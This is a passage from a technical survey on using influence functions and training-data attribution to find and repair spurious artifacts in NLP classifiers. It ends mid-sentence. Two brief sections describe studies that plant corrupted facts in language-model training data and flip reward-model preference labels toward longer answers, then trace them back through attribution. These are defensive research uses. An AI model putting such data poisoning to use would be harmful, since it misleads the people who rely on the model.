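$$\nabla_\theta\,(g_p^\top g_z)=H_z\,g_p+H_p\,g_z$$

where H_z and H_p are the Hessians of the loss on the training example and on the probe. Gradient cosine adds two terms for the changing lengths of the gradients. None of this involves inverting a Hessian, but it still takes more computation than ordinary training.

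Embedding tuning, a version that needs less computation, calculates influence from only the final-layer weights for the label that both examples share. As derived earlier, the gradient cosine then equals the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so ordinary backpropagation can minimize the influence loss. The updates still reach all of BERT's layers, since the embedding depends on them.

On TextLen, each round of influence tuning brought the CID close to zero, but it rose again during the ordinary training steps that followed. The prefix still helped reduce the ordinary loss, so the model kept relearning it. Even so, the CID ended well below its level after ordinary fine-tuning.

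### Accuracy as the independent evidence

A low CID is weak evidence of a repair if the model was trained to lower it. Suppose the embedding of a long sentence is (3, 1) with one prefix and (3, −1) with the other. Their cosine is 0.8, so the CID for the final layer is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If training shrinks the second number in every embedding to a tenth of its size and multiplies its final-layer weight by ten, the CID drops to about 0.002, but every prediction stays the same.

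Test accuracy doesn't have this weakness, because the influence loss doesn't include it and the prefix is no help on the TextLen test set. Han and Tsvetkov report averages over five random seeds:

| Method | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.00% | 75.33% |
| Adversarial training | 78.44% | 83.41% |
| Influence tuning | 80.48% | 88.23% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.20% | 87.45% |
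| No prefixes in the data | 84.96% | – |

The baseline, adversarial training, adds a second classifier trained to predict the spurious attribute from the model's embedding, and trains the rest of the model to make that classifier fail.

MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, tests whether a model relies on a grammatical rule rather than a superficial one. The label depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing", as in "the boy who hugged a cat is sneezing". The relative position of "the" and "a" predicts the same label in 99.7% of the 5,000 training sentences and 66.7% of the test sentences.

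On TextLen, influence tuning closed almost four fifths of the gap in CID between the ordinary model and the one trained without prefixes, but only half of the gap in accuracy. Judging the repair by CID would therefore overestimate it.

Influence tuning beat embedding tuning on MSGS by less than one point, and results on this task varied a lot between seeds. Even the eight-point gain from adversarial training was not statistically significant (p = 0.179), although the gains from influence tuning (p = 0.015) and embedding tuning (p = 0.042) were. Han and Tsvetkov suggest that influence tuning did better than embedding tuning because BERT may encode grammar across many layers, but the difference may just be variation between seeds.

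Some of the higher accuracy may come from repetition rather than from removing the cue. Only about 15 of the MSGS training sentences break the rule about articles, so group B has just seven or eight members for nearly every probe. Influence tuning uses those few sentences over and over, and repeating them in ordinary training might have helped too.

The influence loss also has a side effect. Each group mean comes from only three to five examples, so it varies from draw to draw, and the expected loss is roughly

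$$\mathbb E[J]\approx\mathrm{CID}^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{k}$$

where k is the number of examples drawn per group and σ² is the variance of influence within a group. Even with a CID of 0, the loss therefore rewards the model for treating all examples of a class alike, which might improve accuracy by itself. Running influence tuning with randomly assigned groups would show how much of the gain has nothing to do with the prefix.

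Tuning may also have favored the new method. For TextLen, Han and Tsvetkov tried 108 combinations of settings for influence tuning and 24 for adversarial training. They chose among them using a development set in which the prefix was uninformative, and someone working with a real artifact may not have such data.

A larger limitation is that the attribute must be known and labeled. A program can label sentences that contain "nobody", but gender or racial bias in a toxicity classifier would need human annotation. To see how much labeling is necessary, Han and Tsvetkov kept the attribute labels for only a random part of the training set. With 5% of the labels, influence tuning scored 78.24% on TextLen and 81.74% on MSGS, better than ordinary fine-tuning but slightly below adversarial training with all the labels. Embedding tuning did a little better, at 78.84% and 84.90%.

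The MSGS figures are hard to trust. A random 5% of that training set would contain, on average, less than one sentence that breaks the rule, so group B would often be empty. Influence tuning also scored higher with half the labels (93.57%) than with all of them (88.23%). The averages leave out up to two of the five runs in each setting because those runs failed to fit the training data.

Both tasks are artificial, and their cues are much cleaner than lexical overlap, which varies by degree and would need a cut-off to form two groups. The results show that the method can work when researchers know exactly what the cue is, but not how well it would work on a cue that crowd workers produced by accident.

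### Deleting the examples that do harm

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) change the data instead of the training procedure, using MultiNLI and three image datasets. They divide the MultiNLI validation pairs into groups by label and by whether they contain a negation word, and try to raise accuracy on whichever group has the lowest.

They first estimate how much each training example helps or harms each group. For this they use TRAK, an attribution method that compares compressed gradients and averages the results over many models. They then combine the estimates, giving more weight to groups with a high loss:

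$$A_i=\sum_g w_g\,\tau_{g,i},\qquad w_g=\frac{e^{\ell_g}}{\sum_{g'}e^{\ell_{g'}}}$$

Here τ is the effect of example i on group g, and ℓ is the model's loss on that group. If two groups have losses of 1.5 and 0.3, their weights are 0.77 and 0.23. A training example that harms the first group by 1 and helps the second by 2 has a total of −0.77 + 0.46 = −0.31. Jain and colleagues delete every example with a negative total and train a new model on the rest.

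| Method | Attribute labels needed | Worst-group accuracy, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 67.2% |
| Random deletion until groups are equal | training and validation | 67.8% |
| D3M | validation | 76.0% |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 77.7% |

GroupDRO keeps all the data and trains the model to minimize its loss on the worst group. D3M comes close to it with far fewer labels. A variant that infers the groups from the attribution scores reached 75.0%. For MultiNLI, however, the researchers inspected the candidate patterns and chose the one that captured negation.

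Some of the deleted examples may not carry the artifact. In a set of face photos where gender correlates with the age label, Jain and colleagues found many labeling errors among the kinds of photos with the worst scores, such as confusion between platinum blond and gray hair. Deleting mislabeled photos could raise accuracy even if the model had learned nothing from gender.

Deletion can also fail when the new model starts from the old one. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) continued training for 70 epochs without the examples that carried a spurious pattern, and separately used group influence to estimate the effect of removing them. On all three datasets, the models relied on the pattern about as much as before. Training on the remaining examples doesn't necessarily make a model unlearn the pattern.

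Retraining worked better on errors planted in language models' training data. Jiao and colleagues corrupted facts in the data, for example by changing the origin of the Italian cheese caciocavallo to Canada. They then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each corrupted entity and retrained. The retrained models gave the false answers less often, and the reduction was larger when attribution methods ranked the examples than when the baselines did.

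### Emphasizing the exceptions

The opposite approach keeps the data and gives more weight to examples that contradict the cue. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) look for these exceptions without attribute labels. They expect exceptions to have high self-influence, as mislabeled examples do, because the rest of the data barely helps the model classify them.

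Ordinary self-influence was poor at finding the exceptions. In most of Jung and colleagues' image tests, fewer than a quarter of the examples it flagged were exceptions. A fully trained model has also learned some of the real features, which make the exceptions easier for it to predict. Jung and colleagues therefore calculate the scores after only five epochs, when the model relies mainly on the cue, and use a loss that strengthens this reliance. In TextLen, too, the CID was highest early in training. Fine-tuning on the flagged examples and the remaining data raised worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the background usually matches the type of bird.

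Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) leave part of the selection to a person in *HILDIF*. They trained BERT on MNLI and chose five validation pairs as probes. For each probe, an influence method found 10 or 20 training pairs that should lower the model's loss on the probe if they had more weight. An expert rated each training pair's similarity to the probe from 1 to 5, where "similar" meant that both contained the same kind of artifact. The program then used synonyms and back translation to make ten altered copies of each training pair for every point in its rating, and fine-tuned the model on them.

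The table shows accuracy on HANS with 20 training pairs per probe. Each cell lists accuracy on non-entailed pairs first, then on entailed pairs.

| Fine-tuning | Same words | Unbroken stretch | Complete grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% / 99.6% | 1.3% / 100% | 5.7% / 99.0% |
| Random probes, expert ratings | 2.1% / 98.1% | 4.2% / 98.5% | 19.2% / 97.2% |
| Chosen probes, no ratings | 3.8% / 99.3% | 4.0% / 99.2% | 32.3% / 95.0% |
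| Chosen probes, expert ratings | 20.8% / 92.7% | 18.8% / 99.2% | 41.6% / 90.8% |

The best result required both probes chosen for their overlap and an expert who knew what to look for. Overall accuracy on HANS rose from 51.1% to 60.7%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed close to its original level. When the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, the model became better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs. Its accuracy fell by less than a point on entailed pairs and rose by more than 17 points on the others, whereas the fall and rise would have been about equal if it had only started answering "non-entailment" more often. Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs was still far below chance, and only one person supplied the ratings.

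HILDIF builds on *FastIF*, which fine-tunes on influential examples without human feedback and reports an improvement of 2.5% on HANS. When Zylberajch and colleagues ran that version with random probes and no altered copies, overall accuracy stayed at about 51%. The choice of probes and examples may therefore matter more than the influence scores. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes a related tool, CINCER, which finds the training examples that lead a model to flag a new label as suspect and lets a person correct the label, the examples or both.

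### Repairs that start from trusted data

Some newer methods judge training by how much it improves the model on a small validation set without the bias. Min, Lee and colleagues applied this approach to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025). Reward models learn from human choices between two chatbot answers and then guide the chatbot's training. The researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels in a training set to favor longer answers. They then calculated each training example's influence on the loss over a validation set of 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred a short, helpful answer.

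The scores separated flipped from unflipped labels with an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on distance or model uncertainty. As few as 50 validation examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With a validation set from another source, the AUC fell to 0.62.

Min and colleagues also reversed the labels of harmful examples and retrained, which improved accuracy on the set of short answers. They had used that same set to identify the harmful examples, so the improvement is partly circular, like a lower CID after influence tuning. Their survey of the original labels is more independent evidence. People judged 47 of the 100 most harmful examples to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

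*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of training examples whose gradients have low cosine similarity with the validation gradient. It also looks at how much of each gradient comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning before it. The tests used three synthetic tasks and a model with only 3.2 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about large models.

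One step in their method is also questionable. When the cosine is below 0.3, they remove the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. That part is harmful if the cosine is negative, but it would have improved validation performance if the cosine is between 0 and 0.3.

### What a successful repair proves

If a repair raises accuracy on examples where the cue is misleading and leaves it about the same elsewhere, the original model probably relied on the cue. The evidence is stronger if the repair helps only when the cue correlates with the label in the training data. Jung and colleagues tested their repair on versions of CIFAR-10 in which image corruptions correlated with the labels to different degrees. It raised accuracy by 9.1 points when 5% of the images broke the correlation and by 3.3 points when 20% did. When the corruption was unrelated to the label, the repair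 lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. A method that improved training in general would probably not produce this pattern.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the influence scores found the right examples, because methods that don't use such scores can also succeed. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) applies a fixed perturbation to each training input and flags the inputs whose predicted label changes. Rebalancing the data with these flags raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

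One could test the influence scores by repeating the repair with the same number of examples, matched for label and attribute but with scores near zero. If that worked equally well, the model's reliance on the artifact would still be a good explanation of its errors, but ranking examples by influence would have added nothing to the repair.

A failed repair is harder to interpret. The diagnosis may be wrong, thousands of remaining examples may reinforce the same cue, or the new model may have inherited it from the old one. Removing a cue's effect also doesn't require finding the training examples responsible for it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) leave the training data and the model unchanged. They use a second model to write versions of each input with a different value of the shortcut, then take a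 weighted average of the predictions. Their best variant approached the performance of models fine-tuned on balanced data.

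## Finding artifacts nobody has named yet

The quadratic coefficient, the CID and most of the repairs require someone to first propose a specific artifact, such as word overlap or a prefix, that a program can look for in the training examples. Without a proposed artifact, a researcher has only a ranked list of influential texts and must guess what they have in common.

The list for the probe about the secretary and the manager could suggest several artifacts. Han and colleagues print four supporters and two opponents, and in all six the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. Two also report what someone said ("said Lillian Carter", "said John"), three rearrange a phrase, as when "Inverse price caps" becomes "Inward caps on price", and four are very short. Han and colleagues had a reason to look for overlap because they had taken the probe from HANS, but someone who had never heard of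 HANS could have settled on reported speech.

Highlighting the words that matter would narrow the choice. Highlighting words in the probe can give quite different results from highlighting words in the training examples.

### Salient words and influential examples

A saliency map highlights the words of the probe. Han and colleagues give each word t, with embedding e(t), the score

$$s(t)=-\nabla_{e(t)}L_{\hat y}\cdot e(t)$$

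This estimates, to first order, how much the loss for the predicted label would rise if the word's embedding shrank to zero. A word with a positive score supports the prediction, and one with a negative score counts against it. They then divide each score by the sum of the absolute scores in the text, to make scores comparable across texts of different lengths.

Such a map doesn't show where the model learned to respond to a word. It also can't show lexical overlap directly, because overlap is a relation between two sentences and each score applies to a single word.

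Han and colleagues tested whether saliency agrees with influence by picking three words from each probe: the one with the most positive saliency, the one with the most negative, and one in the middle. For each word, they looked up the training examples that contained it and had the predicted label. Examples containing the word with the most positive saliency generally had the highest influence on the sentiment task, but the trend was the opposite on the inference task.

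They also deleted each word from the probe, recalculated the influence scores, and counted how many of the top-ranked training examples stayed at the top. The models were trained on 10,000 examples, so the top 0.1% is ten examples and the top 1% is a hundred.

| Deleted word | Sentiment, top 10 | Sentiment, top 100 | Inference, top 10 | Inference, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
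| Middle | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Han and colleagues expected that deleting the word with the most positive score would change the ranking most, because the model should become less confident without it and might even change its answer. This happened on sentiment analysis, but on natural language inference, deleting the word with the most negative score changed the ranking more. They conclude that the two kinds of explanation don't agree on that task.

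On inference, deleting either the most positive or the most negative word replaced at least half of the top ten, while deleting the middle word replaced only a fifth. So saliency did pick out words that the ranking depends on, but the sign was wrong. This may be because the score is an estimate for small changes, while deleting a word from one sentence of a pair can change how the two sentences relate. A deletion that flips the prediction would also reverse a two-label ranking if the scores follow the new prediction. It would help to know how often deleting the most negative word flipped the prediction.

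Han and colleagues suggest that saliency may be enough for sentiment analysis and that influence suits natural language inference better. The experiments don't show which explanation is right when the two methods conflict, but they do give a reason to look at the words in the training examples as well as those in the probe.

### Scoring the words inside training examples

Pezeshkpour and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called training-feature attribution, which highlights the words inside influential training examples that account for their influence. The whole procedure goes as follows:

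1. Choose a validation set to supply the probes.
2. Rank the training examples by their influence on each probe's prediction.
3. Score the words inside the highest-ranked training examples.
4. Combine the scores across examples and probes, and look for a pattern.
5. Edit the suspected feature in some inputs and check whether the model's predictions change.

The third step uses ordinary feature attribution on an unusual target. A saliency map explains the model's loss or output, whereas here the quantity to explain is the influence score 𝓘(z, p). With the gradient method from above, the score of word t in training example z would be

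$$a(t)=\nabla_{e(t)}\,\mathcal I(z,p)\cdot e(t)$$

The same training example can therefore have different highlighted words for different probes.

The small logistic model from earlier shows what this step does and how it can mislead. The probe contains only the cue. Training example A, labeled "positive", contains both the cue and the core feature. The table gives scores for A's two features, computed by the formula above and by deletion, which means removing a feature and recording how far the influence score falls.

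| Influence score | Feature scored by | Core | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | gradient × input | −0.028 | +0.004 |
| Gradient dot product | deletion | −0.040 | +0.032 |
| Gradient cosine | gradient × input | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Gradient cosine | deletion | −0.29 | +0.71 |

The cue has the only positive score in every row, which is right, because A supports the prediction only through the cue. But with the dot product, the core feature's score is larger in absolute value. The core feature makes the model more confident about A, which shortens A's gradient and lowers A's influence. A heatmap colored by absolute value would highlight the core feature instead of the cue. Gradient cosine reduces this problem because it ignores the length of A's gradient.

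For the fourth step, Pezeshkpour and colleagues offer three ways to read the results. A person can inspect heatmaps of the influential training texts, or a program can count the words highlighted most often. The third way is to train a bag-of-words classifier to separate the most influential examples from the least influential, and treat the words with the largest weights as possible artifacts.

Word counts have to be corrected for common words, since "the" will appear in almost any list. The classifier doesn't need this correction, because a word that is equally frequent in both groups doesn't help separate them. But as with the overlap measures, the label alone can explain the result. If the model calls a comment hateful, the classifier may just learn the vocabulary of hateful comments, unless its training examples all have the predicted label.

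A bag-of-words classifier also doesn't represent relations between words. If the artifact is word overlap between premise and hypothesis, there may be no particular word that recurs across the influential pairs, and the classifier will find nothing. A heatmap is more useful here because a reader can notice that the highlighted words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise.

### Influence through shared words

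In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) get word scores from the influence calculation itself. Their method, TracIn-WE, applies TracIn to the word embeddings, which are the first layer of a language model. The loss on a text doesn't depend on the embeddings of words that the text lacks, so the gradient for those words is zero. The dot product of two gradients then reduces to a sum over the words that the training example and the probe share:

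$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,p)=\sum_{w\in z\cap p} g_{z,w}^\top\, g_{p,w}$$

Here g_{z,w} is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the embedding of w. Each term in the formula is the contribution of one word, and the sum over checkpoints is left out.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a training comment labeled non-toxic. It says that people too lazy to fix tags are helping an AI takeover, and it ends with "end it. kill it now." Of the two toxic probes, one calls the reader too lazy to remember anything, and the other mentions lazy summer days and then urges suicide. The table shows the main contributions.

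| Shared word | Probe that insults the reader | Probe that urges suicide |
|---|---|---|
| lazy | −7.6 | −0.25 |
| end | −0.3 | −3.12 |
| to | −0.15 | +0.54 |
| Total score | −9.2 | −3.45 |

The training comment opposes both predictions because it has the opposite label, but it does so through "lazy" in one case and "end" in the other. All three texts contain both words, so matching words alone would not have separated the two cases.

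A word's gradient also depends on context, because it passes through all the higher layers before reaching the embedding. Yeh and colleagues compared the gradients for "not" in four invented inference pairs. The gradients had a similarity of 0.34 when "not" negated a similar statement in two pairs with the same label. The similarity was −0.12 when the second pair had the opposite label, and close to zero (−0.05) when "not" was part of "not only".

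Yeh and colleagues tested the scores by removing examples and retraining BERT. For toxic comments and news topics, they removed between 10 and 100 of 50,000 training examples. For MNLI, they removed between 20 and 5,000 and used a version that needs less computation because it keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text. The table shows the change in the probability of the correct label, in percentage points, averaged over the numbers of examples removed.

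| Data | Removed | Last-layer TracIn | Word matching | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | supporters | −1.3 | −6.7 | −10.0 |
| Toxic comments | opponents | +2.3 | +6.3 | +14.9 |
| News topics | supporters | −2.1 | −9.0 | −16.6 |
| News topics | opponents | +2.8 | +7.2 | +13.0 |
| MNLI | supporters | +0.6 | −0.4 | −19.8 |
| MNLI | opponents | +2.6 | +0.5 | +16.9 |

The word-matching score replaces the similarity of last-layer representations with a count of shared words that gives rare words more weight. It did better than last-layer TracIn on comments and news but failed on MNLI, so shared vocabulary alone doesn't explain TracIn-WE's success on MNLI.

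The rows for opponents show that confidence rose by 13 to 17 points when they were removed. When Han and colleagues removed opponents, confidence barely changed, which was a reason to distrust that end of the ranking. If the new result holds beyond the 170 probes in these tests, examples that contradict a cue may be easier to find with embedding gradients than with the last layers.

Yeh and colleagues attribute the weakness of last-layer scores to what they call cancellation. Many examples push the same late parameters in opposite directions, so each example has a large gradient but the parameters hardly change. To measure this, they multiply the summed gradient lengths by the step size and divide by the distance the parameters moved. In a small convolutional network for news topics, this ratio was about 6.6 times as high for the bias terms as for the weights. Leaving out the biases improved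 the scores, even though biases make up only 102 of the about 21,000 parameters above the embeddings. Removing supporters then lowered the probability of the correct label by 6.5 points instead of 3.6.

The gradients of different examples are also more similar in later layers, with an average cosine similarity of 0.035 in the first layer of that network and 0.23 in the last. This might help explain why plain last-layer scores found so little overlap in the HANS experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. They had reported similar rankings when using the top five layers, but that also left out the early layers. But cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues also used late layers and did find a pattern.

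TracIn-WE has a drawback for artifacts that aren't words. A HANS probe about doctors and a training pair about price caps both have high overlap between premise and hypothesis, but they share hardly any content words with each other. Influence between them has to pass through tokens that every text contains, such as punctuation and the start and end markers. Yeh and colleagues show that these tokens carry some meaning. For two invented pairs with similar meanings but no words in common, the markers' gradients had a similarity of 1.15, compared with −0.05 for an unrelated pair.

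They also restricted the toxicity test to the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the probe, and kept the embeddings fixed during training. Removing supporters lowered the probability by 1.8 points and removing opponents raised it by 2.6. Both effects are small, but larger than the 0.6 and 1.0 points for last-layer TracIn. Without the common tokens, TracIn-WE had almost no effect. So the method can retrieve related texts that share no content words, but the words it then highlights are start markers and commas, which don't help anyone name the pattern.

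### Four datasets

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried training-feature attribution on four tasks. For film reviews and HANS, they already knew the artifact and measured how often each method revealed it.

In the IMDB film reviews, the artifact is a rating in the text. A rating such as "8/10" at the end of a review reveals the label, so a model can predict the label from the number alone without learning anything about the language of reviews. Highlighting a single token is enough to expose this granular artifact. In HANS, the artifact is lexical overlap, which no single highlighted token can show.

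The variant that worked best depended on the task. Choosing a variant on that basis requires knowing the artifact, so it makes sense to run several when looking for an unknown one, even though this will produce more false leads.

The other two tasks are closer to real discovery. In a hate speech dataset, the tokens the method found included "white". When Pezeshkpour and colleagues masked it, 33.3% of predictions changed, compared with 1.8% when they masked a random token.

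That is strong evidence that the model used the word, but weaker evidence that it shouldn't have. A random token is often something like "of" or a comma, so masking almost any content word would have a larger effect. Masking "white" can also remove the group that a comment attacks, so the remaining text may no longer be hateful. A better comparison would mask other words that name groups and check whether people still gave the masked text the same label.

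The fourth task is BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. Here the suspect was the structure of the question. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reworded questions in two ways:

| Rewording | Predictions that should change | Predictions that did |
|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 0% | 10% |
| Opposite correct answer | 100% | 23% |

Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?", for example, would reverse the correct answer. The model gave the same answer as before to 77% of the reversed questions, so one of its two answers was wrong in each of those cases. Its average accuracy over the original and reversed versions was therefore at most 61.5%.

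The model handled these questions badly, but the figures don't show that it relied on their structure. A model that ignored the question and answered from the passage alone would also keep the same answer when the question was reversed. The 10% in the other row is better evidence that wording played a role, because the meaning stayed the same there. The pattern also doesn't meet Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition of an artifact, which requires a feature to correlate with the label in the training data. It may be more accurate to call it a weakness of the model that a search for artifacts happened to uncover.

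### Whether people notice

A method for finding unknown artifacts is useful only if a person can name the artifact from the method's output. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted artifacts in training data and asked nine graduate students to identify them from different explanations.

| What the students saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% |
| Feature attribution | 31.6% |
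| Both combined | 47.0% |

Influential examples alone were nearly useless, which supports the worry about the six pairs for the secretary and the manager. Students given both kinds of explanation were still wrong more than half of the time. Nine people are too few to say much about the difference between 31.6% and 47.0%, but chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between either figure and 3.7%.

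A larger study of images had more discouraging results. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. One task was to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, with the signal added to pre-puberty images. The others used knee X-rays and photos of dogs.

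They first tested whether each model used these signals. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the class associated with it. They called a model spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class.

Then they ranked training images with influence functions for both kinds of model and recorded, for each probe, the share of top-ranked images from the probe's own class. When the probe contained the signal, this share differed significantly between the spurious and the normal model, and more of the top-ranked images carried the signal, but when the probe lacked the signal, there was no significant difference. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a researcher must already know the signal to choose a probe that contains it.

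They also warn about the class share, which researchers sometimes use to judge the quality of a ranking. A model that relies on the tag can score higher on this measure than a sound model, because the tag leads it to the right class.

The negative result for influence may not be final. The class share is a crude measure because it is 100% whenever a model's top ten images all belong to the right class, whether they resemble the probe in their bones or in their hospital tags. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two distributions are the same. Adebayo and colleagues also saved computation by calculating the scores on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so it didn't fully reproduce the network's behavior.

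Their user study doesn't depend on the class share. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants which spurious signals to look for. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
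|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw influential images gave both the good model and the spurious one a 3, whether or not they had been warned about the signals. The images made them somewhat more cautious about both models than people who saw no explanation and had no warning. Only people who saw concept scores and had been warned rejected the spurious model. Concept scores measure how strongly a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag", affects a class, so they also require the user to already suspect a particular signal.

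In both studies, people got little from influential examples alone. The students in the text study did much better when they also saw which features mattered. The image study didn't test that combination, so it doesn't directly contradict the results for training-feature attribution.

The highlighting step carries a risk, because a gradient map can highlight a conspicuous feature even when the model doesn't use it. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that ignored it. On the dog photos, the maps scored higher for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71).

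Conspicuous words could cause the same false alarms in text. A rare word, such as a name or a slur, may have a large gradient in almost any model and would then be highlighted in many training examples. A comparison with a model trained on data where the word is unrelated to the label would expose this.

It is unclear how far the findings about images carry over to text. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study of planted shortcuts in text by Bastings and colleagues, which found that how well feature attribution works depends on the task, the shortcut and other properties of the dataset. For images, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism and argues that some explanations may work even for unknown signals.

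These tests compare the spurious model with a normal one, but most researchers have no normal model to use for comparison. Explanations from the two models may differ measurably even when the spurious model's explanations look reasonable on their own. Someone with only one model is in the same position as the participants who had not been told about the signals.

### Where the probes come from

Training-feature attribution also depends on its probes. If an artifact affects none of the predictions under study, even a perfect ranking of the training data can't be expected to reveal it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases where a challenging validation set is available. HANS is such a set, but McCoy and colleagues built it because they already suspected overlap. Recovering overlap with HANS probes shows that the method can find a known artifact, but it is weaker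 evidence that the method would have found overlap before anyone suspected it.

Drawing probes at random works only for common artifacts. A random sample of 100 probes has a 63% chance of including a cue that occurs in 1% of examples, but only a 10% chance if the cue occurs in 0.1%.

Using the examples that a model gets wrong on an ordinary test set often doesn't help, because an artifact also predicts the label reliably in data collected the same way as the training data. A cue is more common among the errors than in the whole test set only if the model errs more often on examples with the cue than on examples in general. Suppose a model gets 10% of its test set wrong, and a cue points to the wrong label 7% of the time. Even if the model always follows the cue, it errs on only 7% of the examples that contain it, so the cue is rarer among the errors than in the whole set.

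A dataset built by a different method is a more promising source of probes. If it has three equally common labels and a cue is unrelated to them, a model that always follows the cue will be wrong on two thirds of the examples that contain it. If the model's overall error rate is 30%, the cue will be more than twice as common among its errors as in the whole dataset. Probes can therefore be chosen from the errors without knowing what the cue is.

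A probe can lead to a cue that is missing from the probe itself. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, an ordinary saliency map mainly highlighted the sheep, since the image had no square. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the region highlighted in those images was the square.

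A review classifier that relies on ratings could fail in the same way on a favorable review that has no rating, and the review itself wouldn't show why. This qualifies the claim by Adebayo and colleagues that the probe must contain the signal. They compared only the classes of the top-ranked images, whereas Bacha and George examined a mistake caused by the missing signal and the part of each training image that mattered. But Bacha and George already knew where the square was, so their example doesn't show how often someone without that knowledge would notice it.

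It is difficult to compare training-feature attribution fairly with dataset statistics such as PMI, because the statistics use only the training data, while training-feature attribution also uses a trained model and validation examples chosen to contain the artifact. A fairer comparison would compute each word's z-statistic in both the training and validation sets, then list the words that predict a label only in the training set. If that list contained "white" or the ratings, influence scores would have added little to the search, although they could still show which training examples the predictions depend on.

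Any search over a whole vocabulary will also produce some suspects by chance. If a word occurs in 5% of texts, it will appear in about five of 100 randomly chosen texts on average, but in eleven or more about 1.1% of the time. Among 500 such words, roughly six will look more than twice as common as expected. One remedy is to split the training examples randomly in half, find suspects among the influential examples in one half, and count them again among the influential examples in the other. Splitting only the probes is less reliable, because the same few training texts may rank highly for many probes.

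## Testing whether the model uses the pattern

When a search finds a possible artifact, such as negation words in the hypothesis, three claims about it are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Negation correlates with "contradiction" in the dataset | Counts over the training examples |
| Training examples with a negation shaped this prediction | Influence scores, then retraining to confirm them |
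| The prediction depends on the negation | Edits to the input |

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that a word's correlation with the label doesn't determine whether editing the word changes the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" correlates with positive reviews, but changing "The pizza was amazing" to "The movie was amazing" leaves the review positive. The reverse happens if half of the positive reviews call the food delicious and half say it wasn't disappointing, while half of the negative ones call it disappointing and half say it wasn't delicious. "Delicious" and "wasn't" each appear in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so neither correlates with the label, yet removing the negation always reverses it. A model that reads these reviews correctly depends on words that PMI and the z-statistic would not flag.

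*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which edit something that shouldn't affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that should flip it. A useful invariance test for negation has to remove the negation word and keep the label, but simply deleting the word can change the label, as Joshi, Pan and He show in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022). Their example has the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Without "not", the pair is no longer a contradiction, so even a perfect model would change its answer.

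One could instead keep the cue and change the rest of the pair until the label changes, as HANS does with overlap. But the new wording brings other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues found that BERT got 12.9% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but 82.5% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs in which over 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The two figures would lead to very different conclusions about how much BERT relies on overlap.

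### From candidate patterns to tested ones

*UNMASK*, a pipeline by Ravuru and Srivastava, uses no influence scores, which makes it a good standard of comparison. On MNLI it works as follows:

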